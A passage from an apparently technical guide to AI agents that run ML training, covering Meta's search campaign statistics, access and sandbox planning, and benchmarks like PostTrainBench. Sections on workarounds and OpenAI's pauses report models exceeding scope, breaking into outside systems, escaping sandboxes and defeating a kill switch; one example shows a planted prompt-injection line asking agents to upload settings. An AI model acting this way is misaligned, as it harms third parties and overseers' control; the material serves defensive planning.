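In each iteration, the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, researched ideas, chose about seven changes and wrote each as a separate edit. The harness then trained these candidates in parallel, alongside a variance probe. Over 31 days and 131 iterations, 1,097 candidates finished and the harness accepted 325 (29.6%). The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, which would cost around $1.3 million at the hourly rate of $3.49 from the post-training campaign in *Athanor*. In a live test, the final model increased the number of searches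 by 0.23%.

In an earlier campaign on the same model, the engineers had chosen a poor objective. They asked the agent to raise Click AUPRC, which measures how well a model separates the suggestions people click from those they don't. The agent's offline gains did not reliably carry over to live users, and an engineer had to work out why. Many clicks are easy to predict because the person is using the search bar to reach a page they already have in mind. A model can raise its score by assigning these clicks higher probabilities, even though the person would have reached the page anyway.

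For the second campaign, the engineers chose a weighted sum of two errors:

objective = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream-engagement error

The second error concerns what people do after the click, or downstream engagement. Both errors are normalised entropies, which divide the model's average prediction error (log loss) by the error from always predicting the overall rate. Lower is better, and a value of 1 is no better than that constant guess. The engineers gave downstream engagement the larger weight because, in earlier experiments, better predictions of it had correlated more closely with better live results than better predictions of clicks alone. They give no calculation for the value 0.7, so the weights are best read as an informed judgment.

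The objective fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388, an improvement of about 3.4%. Click error fell by 0.0110 and downstream error by 0.0273, so the agent did not reduce one by increasing the other. Several of the accepted changes were designs the team had never tried on this model, such as a learned gate on the output of its attention layers.

The two largest contributions, however, came from changes to the training settings for the downstream task. One change reduced label smoothing, which treats the "no" answers in the training data as slightly uncertain so that the model doesn't become overconfident. The other removed label smoothing and gave the task more weight. Normalised entropy penalises inaccurate probabilities even when the suggestions are in the right order, so part of this gain may come from better calibration rather than better ranking, and the offline score doesn't separate the two.

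### Variance probes and the 0.0005 threshold

Meta's harness accepted a candidate only if it beat the variance probe from its own iteration by at least 0.0005. The engineers took this margin from the average difference in the objective across past variance probes. The margin is too small to rule out chance, because identical runs often differ by more than their average difference.

If 0.0005 is the average absolute difference between two identical runs, and these differences are normally distributed around zero, then their standard deviation σ is about 0.00063, because the average absolute difference is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. A change that has no effect is equivalent to another run of the same model, so it would pass whenever chance put it at least 0.0005 ahead. That is a lead of 0.80 standard deviations, which would happen about 21% of the time. If none of the 1,097 candidates had any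 effect, about 230 would still have passed.

Requiring a second, independent pass would cut the rate to 21% of 21%, or 4.5%, about 50 candidates. To be independent, the second pass needs both a new run of the candidate and a new probe, because reusing an unlucky probe would make the candidate look better than it is both times. The table compares these rules with a higher threshold under the same assumptions.

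| Acceptance rule | Useless changes that pass, out of 1,097 | Chance that a real gain of 0.001 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, 0.0005 | about 230 | 79% |
| Two comparisons with the same probe, 0.0005 | about 100 | 67% |
| Two comparisons with separate probes, 0.0005 | about 50 | 62% |
| One comparison, 0.00106 | about 50 | 46% |

Doubling the threshold takes no GPU time but rejects more of the small real gains. Rerunning the 325 accepted candidates, with one new probe for every seven candidates, would have taken about 370 more runs and increased the campaign's GPU time by a little over a quarter.

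Because seven candidates are compared with the same probe, lucky passes also come in clusters. A useless candidate has a 45% chance of passing when the probe comes out one standard deviation worse than usual, but under 2% when it comes out one standard deviation better. If most candidates in an iteration pass, that is a reason to suspect that the probe came out unusually badly.

The 21% estimate depends on how the engineers calculated the 0.0005 figure, and *MLE Agents* gives neither the formula nor the distribution. If 0.0005 is the standard deviation of the difference between runs, a useless change passes 16% of the time, or about 170 times in 1,097. If it is the average distance of a single run from the mean of many, a useless change passes 29% of the time, or about 310 times, which is nearly as many changes as the harness accepted. The shape of the distribution matters less, since assuming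 a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution only lowers the estimate to 18%.

These counts don't estimate how many of the 325 acceptances were luck, because not all the candidates were useless. Suppose every candidate either was good enough to pass every time or had no effect. If those with no effect passed 21% of the time, about 117 of the 325 acceptances would be good changes and 208 would be lucky. Harmful changes rarely pass, so there would be fewer lucky acceptances if some of the candidates were harmful.

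Some acceptances were clearly mistakes. Some changes that stayed in the final model had made the objective worse, and the agent removed another after 18 later experiments showed that it did harm. The engineers say the 325 acceptances should be read as "search decisions", which is the right description. The acceptance rate rose from 15.6% in the earlier campaign to 29.6%, but this is weak evidence of better ideas, both because acceptances are search decisions and because the objective and the amount of searching had also changed.

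The total improvement is much less likely to be luck than the individual gains that make it up. It is about 45 times the threshold, while picking the luckiest of 1,097 identical runs would gain only about 0.0014. But every run is scored on the same stored evaluation examples, so an agent may gradually fit their peculiarities. Variance probes can't detect this because they are scored on the same examples.

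### Whether a stricter rule helps

Experiments on whole campaigns give only mixed support for tightening a rule that lets useless changes through. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested loops in which language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions the loop had not used when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. The scores were inflated because each loop kept choosing whichever version had been luckiest on the same few questions.

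Yet none of the stricter rules they tried reliably led to better final instructions. One rule used half the questions to pick a winner and the other half to confirm it. On average, it scored 1.6 points lower than keeping any change that improved the score, though the difference could be chance. Requiring a conventional significance test reduced the gain on one task by 7 to 12 points. These figures don't transfer directly to Meta's campaign, because the loops edited instructions rather than training code and their noise came mainly from small test sets.

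The general reason probably does transfer. Accepting a useless change doesn't lower the score on average, while rejecting a good one certainly loses its gain. A change accepted on a lucky score can also make a simple loop stricter, because later changes must beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, although they did not establish how much it matters. Autoresearch is exposed to it because it compares new runs with a stored best score. Meta's probes reduce the problem by remeasuring the baseline in each iteration.

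However, a careful rule need not sacrifice much improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compares eight acceptance rules over 30 runs each. Taking the best-scoring candidate improved the system by 7.04 points. A Bonferroni-style rule, which requires stronger evidence the more tests the loop runs, improved it by only 2.35. A new rule designed for reused benchmarks improved it by 7.02 while accepting far fewer changes. In three of the runs, the new rule accepted 10 changes, none of them false improvements, while the simple best-score rule accepted 35, 6 of them false.

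How strict the rule should be depends on what the team wants from the campaign. If the team only wants a better model at the end, a loose rule followed by one rigorous final test is defensible, which is roughly what Meta did. But it is a poor way to learn which ideas work. A loose rule also accepts useless changes, which make the code harder to maintain and may slow the model down, and the agent will read about these false successes when it plans the next experiment. A reasonable compromise is to search with the loose rule, then repeat the comparison for any change the team intends to report, reuse elsewhere or keep even though it slows the model.

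### Diminishing returns within a campaign

A fixed threshold also works less well over time, because good changes become rarer. In Meta's campaign, the best model appeared well before the end, and the later iterations added nothing. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) found the same pattern in public logs of agents improving machine-learning code, where the share of changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards.

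Suppose that 30% of candidates bring a real gain of 0.001 and the rest do nothing. At Meta's threshold, and with the noise estimated above, about 39% of accepted changes would have passed by luck. If only 5% of candidates bring that gain, the share rises to 84%. The harness would still accept about 24% of candidates, compared with 38% in the first case, so the acceptance rate is a poor signal for when to stop. It is better to rerun the current best model and the one from a week earlier several times each, and check whether they still differ.

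A flat curve may mean that the agent has run out of ideas, though, even if the model could still improve. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a test that started from training code a team of agents had already improved. A single autoresearch agent then accepted none of its 100 changes, while the team accepted seven of 93. The first of those seven was an idea the single agent never proposed.

### From offline scores to live effects

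Meta tested the final model on live users for more than a week, showing one group suggestions from the existing ranker and another group suggestions from the new one. Searches rose by 0.23%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.38%. The engineers give no figure for downstream engagement, which carried 70% of the weight in the objective, and describe the effect only as "directionally positive". The test is good evidence that the 325 accepted changes helped overall, but it can't show which ones were responsible.

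It also showed that the new model made suggestions slower to appear on the screen. The objective contained only prediction errors, so it did not penalize a change for making the model slower. Some of the accepted changes made parts of the network larger, which may have contributed to the slowdown. Meta reported the slowdown together with the gain and treated it as a tradeoff of the launch.

A team can avoid part of this by adding guardrails, which are limits on quantities that the agent isn't trying to improve. The company with the product manuals might ask for more correct answers while requiring that answers take no more than two seconds on average. The harness can then measure speed and reject slow candidates before they reach a live test. Guardrails only cover quantities that someone thought to list, so the team still needs to track more than the objective during live tests.

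*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube splits the work into two loops, each run by an agent. The offline agent proposes and trains changes to the video-ranking model. The online agent decides each day which changes to test in a live experiment, ranking them by their expected effect on business measures such as user satisfaction, subject to guardrails. Both agents read the same journal of past results, so the offline agent can avoid kinds of changes that looked good in training but failed with users.

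The same work gives another example of a score that rewards easy cases. YouTube's agents may change the reward, which defines what the ranking model should predict. A model that predicts only clicks will have a lower loss than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction because its task is easier, so comparing losses would favour the simplest reward. For these changes, YouTube instead scores candidates by how well their predictions match an outcome not included in the reward, such as whether people went on to watch a video for a long time.

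The live effects were small. On one main part of YouTube, the agents' seven launches changed a site-wide measure by between −0.02% and +0.06%, and four of the seven effects were statistically significant. Two of the other three launches sped up training, as intended, without measurable harm. The third improved its own part of the site by 0.12% but had no clear effect on YouTube as a whole. The agents tuned one set of four reward settings using only live experiments, with no offline score. In two weeks they found a combination that improved both measures, which engineers had failed to do in several months.

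*AgentX* (2026), on a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives the clearest count of how many offline wins also work with live users. In a separate study of model designs, 180 experiments ran to completion and 104 beat a simplified version of the company's ranking model on public datasets. The company tested 22 of them on live users. Five had a positive effect, and two were good enough to launch. The drop is probably steeper than it would be with a well-matched objective like Meta's second one, because the public datasets lacked much of the information that the real system uses.

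AgentX keeps a change after a live test only if the effect is large enough and statistically significant, and the change does no unacceptable damage to other measures. In offline experiments, it also checks whether the gain came from the intended cause. Before each experiment, the agent states what the training logs should show if the idea works as intended. In one case, a new gate inside the network brought a gain of 0.0003, but the logs showed that the gate's output had stayed near zero throughout training, so the system did not record the gain. After a one-line fix, the gate worked and the gain rose to 0.0022. This check takes almost no compute compared with another training run, and it catches gains that would pass a threshold but don't come from the intended change.

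*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) makes the general argument that one score should not both guide a search and certify its result. The agent needs the guiding score hundreds of times, so computing it must take little time and compute. The certifying test can take far more of both, but the agent must not be able to optimise against it. Meta, YouTube and Kuaishou use live experiments as the certifying test. These experiments can also show when the guiding score needs to change, as Meta learned when offline gains failed to carry over.

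## Granting access: credentials, networks, sandboxes and spending limits

An acceptance rule is worth little if the agent can edit the code that applies it. So before the first job runs, the team also has to decide which files, machines and accounts the agent can use. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, a training agent needs a good deal of this access, and the team can go wrong by granting too much or too little.

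### What the agent needs

An agent does most of its work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands on a computer. To use anything beyond that computer, the agent needs credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, which a service accepts as proof of permission. Teams often run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks programs inside it can reach.

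| Access | Harm from granting too much | Breakage from granting too little |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | One wrong command deletes files or stops other people's programs | The agent cannot run or debug its own code |
| Cluster account | The agent fills the queue or cancels colleagues' jobs | The cluster rejects jobs or leaves them waiting for days |
| Model and data repositories | The agent overwrites a shared dataset or publishes private data | The agent trains on an old or partial copy |
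| Package downloads | A malicious package runs with all the agent's permissions | The training code does not start, or runs with the wrong library version |
| Storage | The agent deletes another project's checkpoints or fills a shared disk | A job trains for hours and then cannot save its checkpoint |
| Money | A faulty loop spends the month's budget overnight | The campaign ends halfway through a comparison |

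*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton-led study of two unpublished research questions, gave each agent six days, full use of a virtual machine (a software-simulated computer), the open web, $3,000 of credit for its language model, and additional credit for GPUs. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, which is a fair argument for giving them broad access. If their permissions had been tighter and nobody had been available to loosen them, the work might have stopped on the first night.

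Newer models do not necessarily need fewer limits. OpenAI tested whether its models could finish a task without overwriting a user's data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below the older GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, but matched it when the score also counted finishing the task. In coding work, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user had not asked for, though it rarely did so.

### How restrictions stop the work

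Missing permissions are worst when they produce no error. Suppose the product manuals are split equally among 40 folders and the agent's account can read only 36 of them. If the loading script skips unreadable files, the model will train on only 90% of the manuals. Some services also report a refusal as a different error. GitHub returns "not found" when a token lacks permission to read a private repository, to avoid revealing that the repository exists. An agent may conclude that it has the wrong name and look for another copy.

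Expired tokens tend to cause trouble at the end of a job. If a six-hour token starts when the agent submits a job, and the job waits three hours in the queue and then trains for four, the token expires an hour before the job tries to upload its result. Unless the job saved a copy locally, a run on eight GPUs wastes 32 GPU-hours, or about $112 at *Athanor*'s price of $3.49 per GPU-hour.

A blocked download usually gives an error, but the agent's response can do more damage than the block. If the agent cannot fetch the library version the recipe calls for, it may use an older one already on the machine, which adds an unintended change to the next comparison. Some firewalls drop requests without replying, so a job can hold its GPUs idle until the request times out.

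Approval prompts are a problem mainly at night. If an agent asks permission at 11 p.m. and someone answers at 8 a.m., eight reserved GPUs sit idle for nine hours, which costs about $250. One such prompt every night would leave the GPUs idle for more than a third of the week. Nijkamp and colleagues describe a ten-day campaign in which a person checked in once a day, so a badly timed question could have waited almost 24 hours.

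Asking people for approval more often does not make their decisions more careful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company reviews its environments, the tasks its models practice on in reinforcement learning. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and a person had to rule on each one. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than the company could fix them, and reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training. A team will probably get better decisions if its agents ask for approval only before a few actions, such as deleting shared data. This is easier with the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI trained to follow a confirmation policy that the developer writes. However, the policy works only if the model follows it, so withholding a permission is a stronger safeguard.

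### When the agent works around a restriction

An expired token and a deliberate ban can look alike to an agent in a sandbox, because both make a command fail and leave the task unfinished. Engineers want the agent to renew the token but respect the ban, which agents do not reliably do.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude ran unintended commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or exceeded the limits of its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and briefed the White House. It found minimal real-world impact and considered the cases much less severe than its security incidents that summer. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says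 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The summer's incidents happened in tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, had deliberately enabled internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond that test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default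 in these tests.

Nine in 43 (about 21%) is not an estimate for ordinary training work, because the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking and the task was to break into something. The October cases were much milder, and they are better evidence about everyday agents because they include internal use.

However, such actions can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026 that the company found only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. This suggests that severe cases are rare, but dividing the four cases by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because many of those transcripts probably came from models that couldn't reach the internet.

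Anthropic attributes the summer's incidents partly to its own operational security, which relied largely on the sandbox being configured correctly. It also sees two likely faults in the models, which may have kept believing they were in a simulation despite evidence against it, and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Falsely telling the models that they had no internet access probably made the first fault worse, because it gave them a reason to doubt that the systems they found were real. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the sandbox turns out to allow access.

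It also advises checking that a task is possible, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. A training agent whose dataset is missing would probably do the same. Its instructions should cover failed downloads, for example by telling it to record the failure and move on to another experiment.

The way companies train models may be part of the cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating earned rewards. In tests where another language model simulated every tool, the trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it does not establish that it caused the real incidents, and Anthropic says it is not the only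 cause. A company that rents a model cannot change how it was trained, so it has to rely on limiting what the agent can reach.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in the second half of 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which models being tested for hacking skills left their sandbox and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and code. Fortune (2026) reports that this pause lasted two weeks and led to new rules. Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Agents working at the pace of those in *RSI Arena* could make about 30 more tool calls in that hour.

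On 20 September, monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access because of a configuration error. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the company's kill switch failed. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it.

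Training resumed with tighter limits. These models no longer have internet access during training, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments with several layers of isolation. When the company had its strongest models attack these environments, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between supposedly isolated tasks. So the September gap was not the only one, and OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach.

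OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November and summarised by EconoTimes, describes the resulting arrangement. Monitors follow everything frontier research models do. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for them. A separate system, Control Room, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. Output from frontier research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. Once a model passes a safety review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems.

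These measures take considerable compute and time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it expanded in August has a 20% compute overhead (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*), and it says its stricter evidence requirements slow down releases. A company that fine-tunes a small model with a released agent does not need all of these measures, partly because research models, unlike a released agent, may not have finished their safety training. But the company can easily copy the automatic pause and a stop command that still works when other parts of the system have failed.

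### Leaked tokens and hostile instructions

An agent can leak a credential even without an attacker. During the shadow evaluations run by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent committed an access token to a repository. Deleting the token from the current version leaves it in the repository's history, and anyone who can read that history can use the token until it expires or someone revokes it.

A token can leak in many other places during training work. Many scripts save their settings, including any token among them, beside each checkpoint. Software that scans each commit for text resembling a token will catch common formats but miss unusual ones. Keeping the token hidden from the agent is safer. Anthropic asks outside testers to keep keys for its models outside the sandbox, and a team can do the same for other services with a proxy, a small program that adds the token to each approved request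 after it leaves the sandbox. The agent can still misuse a service it reaches this way, but it cannot publish the token.

Another risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a data file or the notes that accompany code, hoping that a language model will read and obey them. For example, a file of downloaded training examples might include a line telling AI agents to upload their settings to an outside address "for debugging".

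Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. On OpenAI's test of attacks through search results and function calls, GPT-5.1 scored 42%, GPT-5.4 scored 70% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91%. On attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, Sol scored 100%. But if each search or function-call attack has an independent 9% chance of working on Sol, there is a 61% chance that at least one of ten will work. That figure overstates the everyday risk, because ordinary web pages contain far fewer attacks than a test set does. However, the test covers known attacks, and a determined attacker will look for new ones. OpenAI has since trained a model, GPT-Red, to search for new attacks automatically.

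A model that resists every prompt injection is still just as exposed to malicious software, because a package can run code as soon as the agent installs it, and some older checkpoint formats can run code when a program loads them. Blocking outgoing connections helps against both prompt injection and malicious software by stopping stolen data from being sent out. Anthropic now does this by default on its computing clusters.

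### A permission plan for a one-week job

Suppose the company with the product manuals gives an agent a week to train an existing model with 7 billion weights further on the company's own examples, a process called fine-tuning. The agent has last quarter's recipe and expects to make 20 runs of four hours each on eight GPUs. A person approves its access and budget before the week starts.

The harness issues credentials that last six hours and cover only this project, and it renews them while a job is running. The six hours start when the job begins to run, so time in the queue does not count. A six-hour credential that leaks at a random moment has three hours left on average, compared with three and a half days for a week-long one. Someone has to build the renewal step, and because it can break, jobs save their results locally before uploading them.

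The sandbox has no general internet access. The agent installs software from an approved mirror, a company-run copy of packages that someone has checked, and an engineer downloads the base model and manuals in advance. This reduces exposure to malicious packages and keeps library versions fixed between runs. Preparation takes perhaps half a day, and the agent cannot look things up or use a library that nobody thought to include. It can add the missing library to a list that an engineer reads each morning and move on to another experiment. These limits are tolerable for a known recipe but would hinder open-ended research much more.

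The agent can read the manuals but can write only to a separate storage area, so a bad command can destroy at most a week's work and cannot damage the model that customers use. A full checkpoint, including the optimizer's state, takes roughly 14 bytes per weight, or about 100 gigabytes for this model, so keeping one from each of twenty runs takes 2 terabytes. A 3-terabyte limit leaves some room for failed runs and prevents the agent from filling a disk that others share.

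The agent has no write access to the evaluation, which removes the simplest way to tamper with the score. It submits a checkpoint, and a separate job runs the 500 test questions and returns the score. The questions are hidden from the agent because they could otherwise end up in the training data. This also means the agent cannot see which answers were wrong, so the team gives it another 100 questions to study. If the scoring program breaks, the agent cannot repair it and may have to wait until morning.

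The compute cap is 800 GPU-hours, or about $2,800, which covers the 640 hours of planned runs plus 25% for failures and repeats. When the agent submits a job, the cluster's scheduler reserves the job's maximum of 40 GPU-hours (five hours on eight GPUs) against the cap, then returns whatever the job does not use. If the cap counted only finished jobs, the agent could submit fifty at once before any usage was recorded. Because each job needs a full reservation, the last 40 GPU-hours may go unused. The scheduler also limits the agent to eight GPUs at a time, so even if the counter fails, a week cannot cost more than about $4,700.

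Language-model use needs its own cap because the scheduler cannot track it. If it accounts for 9% of the total cost, as in *Athanor*, it will come to about $280. Providers offer tools for setting caps, such as those described in OpenAI's *New usage analytics and updated spend controls for enterprises* (2026). A cap only prevents overspending, though. In both main shadow evaluations, the agents spent less than half of their language-model credit, despite encouragement to use the rest, and still submitted papers that fell short of their own standards.

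The stop command acts directly on the cluster and the accounts, without messaging the agent. It first blocks new submissions and revokes the credentials, then ends the agent's process and cancels its jobs. If it cancelled the jobs first, a harness that restarts dead jobs, which most long campaigns need, would bring them straight back. The company also copies OpenAI's rule for outages and pauses jobs if the stop service does not respond, so a fault in that service will sometimes interrupt a healthy run. With hourly checkpoints, each interruption loses at most eight GPU-hours, or about $28.

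Before the week begins, an engineer spends an hour testing the setup with a tiny job, which costs another $28 on eight GPUs. The job should install a package, check that the number of manuals matches the known total, renew a token, save a checkpoint and get a score. The engineer then tries actions the plan forbids, such as opening an outside website and changing a test question, and finally uses the stop command while the job is running.

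## Running training jobs: data, launch, waiting and recovery

Once the company's agent has access and a budget, it can start the first of its twenty runs. In each run, it prepares the data, launches the job, waits, finds the checkpoint and scores it.

### One post-training job from start to finish

The agent first turns the company's questions and answers into training text. A chat model reads a conversation as one long string, with special markers separating the customer's question from the model's answer. The arrangement of these markers, called the chat template, differs between models. If the agent trains with one template and the scoring program uses another, the model may answer badly even if it has learned the manuals, for example by running on past the end of its answer. Nothing crashes, so the agent may look for the fault in the data or the learning rate. Printing a training example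 and a test question exactly as the model receives them usually reveals the mismatch within a minute.

The agent then has to pack the examples. They differ in length, but GPUs work best on sequences of one fixed length, so training code joins several short examples into each sequence. If an average example has 500 tokens (the word pieces a model reads) and a sequence holds 4,096, giving each example its own sequence would waste about 88% of the space. Bad packing code may cut an answer in half at the end of a sequence, or include one customer's question in the model's input while training it to answer another's. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that even strong agents made packing errors and used wrong templates when they built their own datasets. These mistakes produced poor training data and often crashed the code that loads it.

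A job may run out of memory at launch, because a GPU has to hold the weights, the optimizer's state and the intermediate results for every example in the batch. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), a study of 11 months of jobs on two Meta clusters, classes this error as a bug in the user's program, so resubmitting the job unchanged won't help. Halving the batch size usually fixes the error but also changes the experiment, unless the agent adds up the corrections from two half-size batches before each update.

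A job can also start correctly but need more time than the agent has. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to teach a small model to write Python functions. The agent started training with two passes over 203,178 examples, and a timeout killed the command after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with 38% of the work done. At that speed the job needed almost 15 hours, which the agent could have worked out from the first few minutes of the log. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training.

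A training job's loss may explode while it runs. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a talk from Argonne National Laboratory, describes an 80-billion-weight model whose loss exploded within 14 steps under three different optimizers. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the correction the training code computes, became infinite one step before the loss did, while the loss still looked flat. Every later step starts from ruined weights, so the training code should stop at once. Foreman's remedy was to raise the learning rate more slowly at the start and cap the size of each correction.

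When training ends, the agent has to find the checkpoint and load it. Opus 4.5's first attempt to score its model failed because the saved folder lacked a configuration file. The agent worked out which file was missing, copied it from the original model and got a score of 28.7%. Another round of training raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in language-model use.

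That error was easy to repair because it stopped the evaluation, but scoring the wrong model is harder to notice. Many evaluation scripts send questions to a server that has loaded the model, and if the server from the previous experiment is still running, the script scores the old model. An agent that has lost the path to its latest checkpoint may also load an earlier one by mistake. The harness can guard against both errors by storing each score with a checksum, a short fingerprint of the weights the server loaded.

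### PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to test whether agents can get through this whole sequence alone. The agent receives a base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. The four base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The seven tests cover school arithmetic, competition mathematics, Python, graduate-level science, health advice, creative writing and function calling (writing correctly formatted requests to other software). Pairing each model with each test gives 28 jobs, each using up to about $30 of GPU time. A language model checks for cheating, and an agent that trains on the test or submits a model other than the one it was given gets the base model's score.

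The overall score is an average of the test scores, each weighted in proportion to 1/(official score − base score). The official scores come from the makers' own post-trained versions of the same models. These versions gain about 27 points on competition mathematics and 83 on function calling, so one point in mathematics counts about three times as much as one in function calling.

The best agent on *PostTrainBench* in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official ones. A later version reports 27.9% for the best agent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and 39.0% for its own harness running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It didn't test newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

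Some of this gain comes only from better formatting. Base models often know an answer but write it in a form the scoring program rejects, and with a few worked examples in the prompt they reach 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily and to find further gains much harder. The leading agents now score above 30%, but their results vary by test. The models GPT-5.6 Sol trained scored 94% on function calling, above the official models' 85%, but 7.5% on competition mathematics, where the official models scored 29%. The official models took thousands of GPU-hours to train, but they also have to perform well across all kinds of tasks, whereas the agent trains a separate model for each test.

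Agents also left much of their GPU time unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three of their ten hours, although longer runs in the same harness tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues tried giving agents 20 hours but abandoned the experiment because many stopped before the tenth hour. These were older models, and the agents in *RSI Arena* later kept going for six days. A harness can still guard against early stopping by requiring the agent to give a reason before it ends a run with budget left.

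The harness greatly affects a model's score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code, 7.3 points lower than in *TrainExplorer*. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several other harnesses built for the benchmark, most of which add structure to the agent's work. AutoTrainess, from June 2026, was one of the first, and Yu and colleagues tested which of its components mattered.

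### Replacing the command line with fixed interfaces

An agent with only a command line writes its own code for every stage, often differently each time. AutoTrainess gives the agent four interfaces made up of written rules and, for some stages, ready-made scripts.

The data interface makes the agent read the evaluation script and chat template before it chooses a format. The agent then checks the finished examples for errors, duplicates and leaked test questions, and approves them, rebuilds them or looks for another source. The training interface limits the agent to one software library, requires a small trial run before a full one, and saves the final model in a form the evaluation can load. If a job fails, the agent has to fix it without switching libraries.

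The evaluation interface uses the benchmark's own script, keeps the raw answers and has the agent summarise 15 of them chosen at random. The agent must also classify each main failure as a data, training or template problem. A fourth interface covers logging and planning. Each experiment gets one entry, which records the starting checkpoint, data, settings, result and next step.

With GPT-5.4 in Codex, the average score rose from 23.21 to 26.94. That gain alone could be chance. Rank and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.4 points between repeat runs of GPT-5.4, so the difference between two single runs would typically vary by about 3.4 points. But scores also rose by 3.6 points with GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and by 7.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and gains in all three comparisons are more convincing than a gain in one. The scores aren't directly comparable with the main leaderboard, because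 Yu and colleagues used an H20, a GPU with much less computing power than the H100.

They then removed one interface at a time, using GPT-5.4 and one base model, Qwen3-4B.

| Version of AutoTrainess | Score | Training commands that failed | Evaluation commands that failed | Trained models sent for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four interfaces | 32.6 | 7.2% | 7.6% | 111 |
| Without data | 29.1 | 12.7% | 7.0% | 95 |
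| Without training | 20.2 | 6.7% | 12.0% | 58 |
| Without evaluation | 24.0 | 6.6% | 22.8% | 70 |
| Without logging and planning | 24.1 | 3.2% | 19.6% | 30 |

Removing the evaluation interface tripled the share of evaluation commands that failed. Removing the training interface left training failures about the same but raised evaluation failures from 7.6% to 12.0%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to checkpoints no longer being saved in a consistent place. Without the log, the agent could still run the evaluation script but lost track of which model to score and which server was running.

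The scores are harder to interpret. A bare command line scored 26.7 on the same base model, so three of the four incomplete versions did worse than having no interfaces at all. The interfaces may depend on one another, for example if the evaluation rules assume the file layout that the training scripts produce. The low scores could also be due to chance. If results on one base model are twice as noisy as an average over four, the difference between two versions would typically vary by about 7 points. In that case, the 12.4-point drop without the training interface is suggestive, but the drops of about 8.5 points are weak evidence. The failure rates show more directly where each interface helps, but they count only commands that visibly failed, so they miss any evaluation that ran smoothly on the wrong model.

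### How an agent waits

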